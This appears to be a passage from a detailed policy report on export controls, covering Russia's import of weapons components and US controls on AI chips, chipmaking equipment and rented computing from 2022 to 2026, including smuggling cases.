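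Emlinger and Lefebvre found an even larger price rise, of 122 per cent, for high-priority goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions. They attribute most of the general increase in Russia's import prices to sellers who raised their margins once Western competitors had left. For high-priority goods, however, their results imply that sellers raised prices by about 45 per cent, while the gap between the seller's price and the price at the Russian border grew by 53 per cent. They interpret this gap as transport and insurance, but the increase seems large for shipping chips, so the gap may also include middlemen's commissions or false declarations.

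The latest estimates of the premium Russia pays depend heavily on the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300 per cent. But when they compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with world prices, the premium was below 50 per cent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently. Russia paid other suppliers little or no premium for some of the largest groups of goods. It also paid China more than other customers did in 2021, before the broad controls, possibly because it bought better goods or smaller batches. Customs codes don't separate good bearings from poor ones, so some of the premium may be for quality.

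Transport has also become more expensive. Sending a container by rail from Suzhou to Moscow cost about $4,300 in July 2025 and about $9,000 a year later, according to ArmyInform's *«No-Limits Friendship» at Triple the Price* (2026), which cites the Foreign Intelligence Service. ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military outlet and has an interest in describing the Russian-Chinese partnership as strained.

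A Western official quoted by UNITED24 Media argued that an 80 per cent price rise almost halves what Russia can buy. That is true if Russia has a fixed budget for parts. But many of the components in its missiles cost a few dollars, and a government at war is unlikely to give up a missile because a five-dollar chip now costs twenty. Higher prices matter more for machine tools, which were already expensive. Russia paid China a premium of nearly 300 per cent for them in 2025, yet they are the only group of priority goods whose imports have grown since the controls began. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices.

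### Whether the controls failed

People who say the controls failed can point to the American chips from March 2026. They can also point to *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026), which reported in September that dozens of American and European parts were still going into Russia's ballistic missiles. Emlinger and Lefebvre argue in reply that no group of countries could expect to cut Russia off completely when others were free to sell. They think the controls worked because they made the goods more expensive, harder to get and lower in quality.

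A better test of export controls than cost alone is whether Russia made fewer or worse weapons than it would have without them. Almost any control raises costs, so nearly every control would count as a success if cost were the only measure.

The evidence on quality is mixed. According to The National's *Microchip empires* (2022), RUSI reported that year that the Russian military was taking chips out of civilian goods such as games consoles, which made its weapons far less reliable. Emlinger and Lefebvre infer lower quality from the lower prices that Russia's new suppliers charged before the war. But the Ukrainian experts who took weapons apart told Bilousova and colleagues that they saw no clear evidence of Russia replacing advanced Western parts with Russian or Chinese ones. Their view deserves more weight than an inference from prices because they examined the parts directly. It also suggests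 that Russia was still getting the parts it wanted.

The evidence that export controls delayed Russian weapons production is not much stronger. Imports were very low for about five months in 2022, but Russia had built up stocks for such a period. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia's capacity to make missiles grew from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 by the end of 2023. Ukraine was asking its allies for stricter enforcement at the time, which gave it a reason to stress such figures. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, one of Bilousova's co-authors, is the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions.

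Egorov and colleagues provide the best evidence of harm to Russian industry. Firms that had relied on goods later banned produced 14 per cent less through 2023, and competitors did not make up the loss. Firms in the military supply chain suffered similar declines. Missile production could still have grown if the government gave missile factories priority for scarce parts, leaving other producers short. In that case, the controls would have reduced what Russian industry could make overall without limiting production of the weapons the government wanted most. In October 2026, Vlasiuk judged that the controls were having some effect, but not enough, as reported in BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»*.

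## The first controls on AI chips, October 2022 to January 2025

Many of the chips in Russian missiles cost a few dollars and come from many manufacturers, while the chips used to develop artificial intelligence cost thousands of dollars each and very few companies can make them. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of the best AI chips to anyone in China, along with the equipment for making them.

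### Why the United States chose chips

A company trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of chips at once. It also needs data, algorithms and skilled staff. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that computing power is easier for a government to control than any of these. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a government can detect a large data centre, count chips and keep them from a buyer.

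The small number of suppliers also helps the controls work. Nvidia, an American company, had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processors that data centres use for AI. It does not make its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The market is still highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, puts one company's share of AI processors at about 86 per cent and Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing at 92 per cent.

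But TSMC and ASML are not American, so the United States needed their governments' help or a way to apply its own rules abroad, and it used both.

### The military reasons and the wider aim

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military reasons for its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to speed up military decisions. It also mentioned the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

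The United States had previously tried to keep such chips only from the Chinese armed forces. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to military supercomputer centres such as China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the new rule, the university bought the banned processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is also meant to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. BIS therefore stopped trying to tell military buyers from civilian ones, which it had struggled to do in the 1990s. It required a licence for exports to any buyer in China and said it would normally refuse. Even an American company could not send the chips to its own data centre there without one.

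Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had described a wider aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but that he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. CSIS described the new policy as "strangling with an intent to kill".

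A year later BIS connected the two aims by arguing that the most capable AI models, called frontier models, had the greatest potential for advanced warfare, so slowing their development in China was a military measure. This reasoning commits the United States to much more than keeping certain computers out of weapons laboratories, because slowing frontier AI requires updating the controls as better chips reach the market.

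### The two thresholds of 2022

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the processing speed limit and the interconnect speed limit.

BIS measured a chip's processing speed by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip worked at several bit lengths, BIS used its highest score. A year later, BIS named this measure total processing performance (TPP).

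Nvidia's A100, then one of the most sought-after AI chips, was just above the limit. Its successor, the H100, was more than three times over it:

- A100: 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = 4,992
- H100: about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = about 15,800

Like MTOPS in the 1990s, TPP is a theoretical maximum. Exporters take the speed from the manufacturer's own manual or brochure.

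Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because the thousands of chips training a large model have to keep sharing their results. BIS set the interconnect limit at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of the A100's interconnect. According to CSIS, the limit was meant to spare fast chips that work in a single machine, such as a games console. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) noted that BIS's limits matched the A100 almost exactly.

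BIS also dealt with clustering, which the limits of the 1990s had not covered. An exporter needed a licence even for many slower chips if it knew that they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer by the combined speed of all the processors within a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. The rule was a sensible response to clustering, but like other catch-all controls, it depended on what the exporter knew.

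### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 had the A100's processing speed, but its interconnect was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 gigabytes per second to less than half of that. Both were far enough below the interconnect limit to need no licence, although the H800's TPP was about three times the processing limit.

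A slower interconnect makes training less efficient, because chips spend more time waiting for data, but buyers can partly compensate with more chips and better software. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later guide to the controls, concluded that BIS had overrated interconnect speed as an obstacle. Manufacturers could also understate the interconnect speed, or sell chips whose interconnect the buyer could speed up afterwards. Gupta and Reddie thought that China could still buy a chip made by the American company Cerebras without a licence. That chip is so large that a whole calculation can stay on it, so its speed in exchanging data with other chips hardly matters.

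By October 2023, BIS had accepted that chips outside its limits could be nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it had restricted. The H800, which Nvidia made for China, had been on sale for almost seven months before the United States blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on the H800 and the H20, another chip that Nvidia made for China.

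The revision that restricted the A800 and H800 took a year. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limit and keep it useful for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

### Performance density and the H20

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the announcement of the revised rules, BIS said that it was dropping the interconnect test. It kept the processing limit of 4,800, which was now enough by itself to restrict the A800 and H800. (*Where the Chips Fall* describes the change as a cut from 4,800 to 1,600, but 1,600 applied only in combination with a new test.)

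A manufacturer could still have sold smaller chips below the limit and left the buyer to connect more of them. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The A100 has a density of about 6. If Nvidia had divided it into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, and would still have needed a licence. Four equal chips would not have needed one, because each would have had a TPP below 1,600, but the buyer would have had to connect four times as many chips.

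The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the full limits, which also included a band just below the restricted chips. The table gives these limits for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
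| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence |

One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but promised to simplify it, and the new limits are easier to calculate. BIS exempted most consumer chips and asked exporters only to notify it of sales of the fastest gaming chips.

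Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below all four lines. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required a notification. Since BIS no longer measured interconnect speed, Nvidia restored it to the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

As a result, the H20 was slow at training but very good at inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. IFP estimated that it was 20 per cent faster at inference than the H100, which China could not legally buy. Inference mattered less to the development of frontier models when BIS wrote the limits. Developers have since begun using it to generate training data, and newer models do more calculation before they answer. Whether to license the H20 became a major dispute in 2025.

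In theory, the supercomputer rule still restricted how Chinese buyers could use the H20. IFP calculated that a data centre could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer. IFP thought Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, had probably already exceeded that limit, but it inferred this from the size of a model Tencent had trained, and nobody had inspected the site.

The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, though BIS expected to approve most sales to countries not under an American arms embargo. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so it now required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. It did not stop Chinese companies from renting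 restricted chips abroad over the internet, but it asked for comments on what to do about that.

### How American rules reached foreign factories

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving American ports would have missed them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule to cover them.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the limits and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The company has probably used American design software, because the three leading suppliers all have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States. The factory also uses American equipment, as every advanced chip factory does. The finished chip therefore comes under American rules even though it has never been in the United States, and the factory needs a licence to send it to China. A factory that ships without one could lose access to the American machines,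 spare parts and engineers that keep it running.

BIS applied a broader version to 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputer centres and AI companies such as SenseTime. According to CSIS, foreign factories could no longer make chips of any kind for them. The United States had already used similar restrictions against the chip design company of the Chinese electronics group Huawei, and forced it out of the market for several years.

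A factory can obey the rule only if it knows who its customer is. IFP reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from TSMC through shell companies. IFP estimated that this was enough for about a million of Huawei's best AI processors. TSMC had the chip's design but did not know who the real buyer was, much like an exporter dealing with an unfamiliar trading company.

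In 2023 BIS gave chip factories a list of warning signs that an order might be for a restricted chip. In January 2025 it told them to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company showed otherwise. Under this rule, a factory can refuse an order without first finding out who owns the customer.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the chip controls depend on the ability to check end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries. The controls provide no means of doing either. The foreign direct product rule has the same weakness, because it gives BIS legal authority over a chip made in Taiwan but no way to track it.

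### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A ban on chip sales alone could have helped Chinese chip designers in the long run. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate CSIS quotes, and its Chinese buyers would have to find another supplier. The United States therefore also tried to keep China from making advanced chips itself.

The industry names each generation of chips by a length in nanometres. The names no longer match the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced chip. In October 2022 BIS restricted equipment for making processors at about 16 nanometres or below, and equipment for two kinds of advanced memory chip. Chinese factories that already made such chips needed a licence even for much more ordinary American equipment. BIS also restricted components that China could use to build its own chipmaking equipment.

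American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories, even with equipment that was not American. Existing rules had mostly applied when Americans knew they were helping a weapons programme. BIS argued that military-civil fusion made this too hard to judge, so it now required a licence even when Americans could not tell what the chips were for. The restriction mattered because chip factories depend on the equipment makers' engineers for advice and repairs.

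BIS imposed these controls without waiting for a supplier regime to act, but said it would replace them with multilateral controls if a regime adopted any. The Wassenaar Arrangement was unlikely to do so, because Russia could block any new control. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, warned in January 2023 that the controls could not keep China far behind unless important partners in Europe and Asia adopted similar ones. It expected the American advantage to weaken over time.

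The most important partners were the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, and in March 2023 it agreed to restrict the most advanced of the company's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Japan began controlling 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The United States and these two partners had agreed on similar controls within ten months, without a treaty or a formal group. The nuclear suppliers had needed about 15 years to agree on a control that covered inverters, but far more governments had to be persuaded.

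### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

CSIS had expected the American equipment rules to be a "devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips, and thought the rules were meant to close the 14-nanometre production line of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. In September 2023 Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

SMIC had done this with deep ultraviolet machines instead of EUV machines, by dividing each complicated pattern into several simpler ones and printing them one after another. Officials could have foreseen this, since TSMC had made its own early 7-nanometre chips in the same way. SMIC also had time to buy equipment, because the Dutch did not agree to restrict the best deep ultraviolet machines until five months after the American rule.

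The phone proved that the controls had not held China at 14 nanometres. It was weaker evidence about AI chips, which are much larger than phone processors, so a single flaw is more likely to spoil one. It also did not show how many faulty chips SMIC threw away or what the good ones cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports the view that factories could make high-end chips without EUV, but significantly less efficiently.

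The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (October 2023) restricted more types of equipment but left some gaps. An American equipment maker could still supply an advanced Chinese factory from a plant outside the United States, as long as no Americans took part in making, selling or servicing the machine. *Where the Chips Fall* also describes two neighbouring SMIC factories, one for advanced chips and one for older types. An overhead track carried silicon wafers between them, so they worked as a single factory, but American rules treated them differently.

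### The memory controls of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS tried to close both gaps. It extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, so that a machine made abroad could come under American export controls if it contained one chip made with American technology. It also told exporters to treat a physical link to an advanced factory as a warning sign. In the same package it added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers, some of which had been supplying Huawei while appearing independent. The United States exempted some allied countries from parts of the rule, partly to encourage them to adopt their own controls.

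The package also included the first controls on high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and traditional memory is too slow. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall* gives 25 gigabytes per second for traditional memory and 3,350 for modern high-bandwidth memory.

High-bandwidth memory was a promising item to control because its supply is even more concentrated than that of some other parts. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could verify an AI agreement. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered the oldest type that BIS restricted, and Huawei's best AI processors relied on Samsung for it.

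BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not memory already attached to a permitted processor. China could therefore still buy it as part of an H20. IFP later proposed that BIS either restrict data-centre chips with such memory attached or add memory speed to the limits.

### Buying before the rules took effect

Chinese companies stocked up before each round of controls, as Iraq and Russia had done. Before October 2022 they bought chipmaking equipment far faster than the market seemed to justify. *Where the Chips Fall* also reports significant stockpiling before the 2023 revision, when the A800 and H800 were still legal.

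The Bureau of Industry and Security put its 2022 controls into force within two weeks of announcing them, with the equipment controls taking effect at once. Some companies said they would have liked more time to prepare. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

News of the plan to control memory exports leaked nearly six months before the rule, and Huawei used the time to buy about a year's supply. With this memory and the dies from TSMC, Huawei had the two parts that Chinese factories were least able to make. For at least a year after the rule, Huawei's output of AI chips would therefore be weak evidence of whether China could manage without foreign memory.

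### The AI Diffusion Rule

*U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) counts four far-reaching updates to the controls in the Biden administration's last months, beginning with the package of December 2024. The broadest was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS published in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

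Earlier rules focused on China and on countries through which chips might reach it. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | 18, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most of the world | All others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Limited by quotas, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
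| Embargoed countries | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, as well as Macau | Licences normally refused |

BIS set the quotas in TPP. A country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the quota. Companies that met strict security conditions could become approved end users and get more chips. IFP notes that one type of approval required a way to verify where the chips were. Like the four tiers of the 1990s, the groups reflected how far the United States trusted each country, but the older rules had limited the speed of each computer rather than the total computing power a country could import.

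The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without training it again. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned that hackers or insiders could steal weights that companies keep private, and that running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original. A Chinese laboratory that obtained the weights of a frontier model would get much of what the chip controls were meant to deny it.

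BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations in total to train the model. At its full rated speed, one H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, but 50,000 would need about three weeks. Even at the lower speeds that chips reach in practice, a country that used its whole quota for one data centre could have trained a model above the threshold within a few months.

BIS applied the control only to models whose developers kept the weights private, since anyone could already download published weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send private weights to most countries, and BIS would normally have refused one for China. But a thief could copy weights as easily as encryption software, so the control would have depended largely on how well AI companies protected their computers.

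## Enforcement and policy reversals on AI chips, 2025 and 2026

Chip companies and allied governments protested the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule that eventually followed. The Diffusion Rule had also restated some older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so companies could no longer be sure that this guidance applied.

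Over the next eighteen months, the United States began to allow sales of better chips to buyers in China while gradually closing routes through other countries.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 export limits. Officials feared that the chips would go into Chinese supercomputers. In August they agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. The payment is hard to explain as a security measure, since it did not change what a Chinese buyer could do with an H20.

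On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further and announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. This chip calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. Trump said the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

One aim of such sales was to keep Chinese companies using American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the policy did not seem to be changing China's push to develop its own chips.

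The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into effect with a rule it announced on 13 January 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that BIS will now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, rather than expecting to refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) explains that the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore can't design another chip for China that only just meets the limits, as it did with the H20.

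Several conditions in the full text in the Federal Register (2026) protect American customers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Its shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

Other conditions concern security. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says. The chips must be exported from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to be shipped to the United States first. The buyer must guard the site and screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places.

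The laboratory can establish what a chip does, but not who will use it in China. The exporter also has to certify that the sale does not break the rules on military users. The January rule therefore relies again on distinguishing military buyers in China from civilian ones, which BIS gave up trying to do in 2022.

IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. That would give Chinese AI laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own chip factories could supply in 2026. Under the 50 per cent cap, Nvidia and its competitors could export a million chips only if they sold two million of the same products in the United States.

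### China's own limits on American chips

In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. By the end of May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips, according to investingLive (2026). The firms were still waiting for permission from Chinese regulators, who were steering support towards domestic chip makers.

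This is new in the history of export controls, since Iraq and the Soviet Union took almost any controlled equipment they could get. It also means that low H200 sales would be weak evidence of how strict American licensing is.

### Chinese companies outside China

Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. After May 2025 some exporters apparently concluded that this requirement had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule. Under that reading, a Chinese internet company could have bought Nvidia's latest chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence.

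On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that it would enforce the requirement. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified rules "in place since 2023". The January rule partly supports this, because it had repeated that BIS would normally refuse such licences. But a requirement will not stop many shipments if exporters think it has lapsed and officials do not enforce it.

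Nobody knows how many chips went to these subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a claim that the number was in the hundreds of thousands, and suggested that such purchases might explain a 366 per cent rise in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. They may explain part of the rise, but Malaysia has also been building data centres for many other customers. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them.

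### Smuggling cases

Some buyers broke the rules instead of using gaps in them. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. The table gives the main cases and separates admitted offences from allegations.

| Defendants | Value | Countries or territories | Outcome |
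|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global | At least $160 million exported or attempted | China, Hong Kong and others | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Two businessmen linked to the same network | Not stated separately | China and Hong Kong | Charged by December 2025 |
| A co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted | Taiwan, south-east Asia and China | Charged in March 2026 |
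| The owner of a California technology company | More than $300 million alleged | Malaysia, Singapore and China | Charged and arrested in October 2026 |

The case against Hsu is the strongest because he admitted the crime. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors allege that others in the network bought chips through intermediaries who posed as the real customers, then relabelled the chips in American warehouses.

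The largest case concerns complete servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in south-east Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. That figure covers everything the company bought, though headlines often give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers were diverted over about three weeks in April and May 2025, and give no figure for other periods.

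They also allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to prepare for an inspection by the Commerce Department. A post-shipment verification should at least confirm where a machine is. If the allegation is true, an official who only looked at the dummies would not have learned where the real servers were.

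The Department of Justice announced the October case in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reported that the defendant allegedly used false paperwork to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Iraq's buyers in the 1980s would have recognised most of these methods.

### How many chips China obtained

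The admitted and alleged diversions in the table add up to about $970 million. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 32,000 chips. The actual number is probably lower, because much of the money was spent on complete servers.

The real number is almost certainly much higher. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since calculated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s. But SemiAnalysis's total could include chips that Nvidia sold legally before the United States restricted them.

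C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, searched public records for individual purchases and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Trade data also showed 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

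C4ADS warned that its figures almost certainly understate the trade, and the server case suggests that they do so by a wide margin. Prosecutors in that case allege diversions over about three weeks that were worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments combined. Competent smugglers do not name restricted chips on customs forms, so the records are good evidence that the trade exists but poor evidence of its size. The estimates by CNAS and SemiAnalysis are better guides to its size, although they differ too much to settle on a number.

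Chinese-owned companies have also bought advanced chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no export licence. Some later leased or sold them to companies in south-east Asia, according to a CBS News investigation summarised in the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, by C4ADS's count. C4ADS thinks Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of deals worth $12 billion, which may include orders Nvidia never delivered. Until November 2026, Megaspeed could legally rent chips located in south-east Asia to Chinese customers, so neither figure proves an offence. Investigators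 needed to know whether the chips were still in the region.

According to the two departments' joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

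The case became a political scandal in November 2026. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. The New York Times had reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said the head of BIS had given permission. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records that account and the department's reply that it had acted "strictly by the book". On 19 November, House Democrats wrote to the commerce secretary to ask what influence Nvidia had been able to use (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026).

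On 8 December prosecutors announced new charges against three defendants (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The indictment ties Megaspeed to the $2.5 billion server case and charges a new defendant, whose firm supplies parts for China's missiles and radars, according to Viviani (*Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, 2026). These allegations, if proven, would connect smuggled AI chips to a military supplier, not only to China's commercial AI companies.

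### The agency that enforces the rules

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, contrasts the scale of the smuggling with BIS's small budget. The agency had about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to license and police all dual-use exports. The servers allegedly diverted to China in about three weeks that spring were worth more than two and a half times that amount. BIS has several hundred employees, and CNAS found that a single officer abroad covered all of south-east Asia and Australia.

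According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department's fines in export cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. A few large settlements could account for the increase, and little of it came from the small fines over exports to Russia. Fines also work best on companies with something to lose, since a trading company set up for one series of orders can close rather than pay.

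### How rented computing escaped the controls

A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre and train a model on them from Beijing without any chip entering China. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. This was a natural reading of rules about shipments of goods and transfers of software, and it mattered little until the chips became important enough to restrict.

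BIS asked for comments in October 2023 on the problem of buyers renting computing power from chips they could not import, but did not act on it for three years. By February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology was calling rented computing "a path of least resistance" for these buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule in November 2026. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies could comment only afterwards.

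### The rule of 19 November 2026, step by step

The new rule does not simply declare that renting out computing power is an export. It controls the chips that go into the data centre. Suppose that a German company wants to buy H100s and rent them to a company with its headquarters in Beijing. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide the Chinese company with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. One H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the threshold works out as:

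12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s

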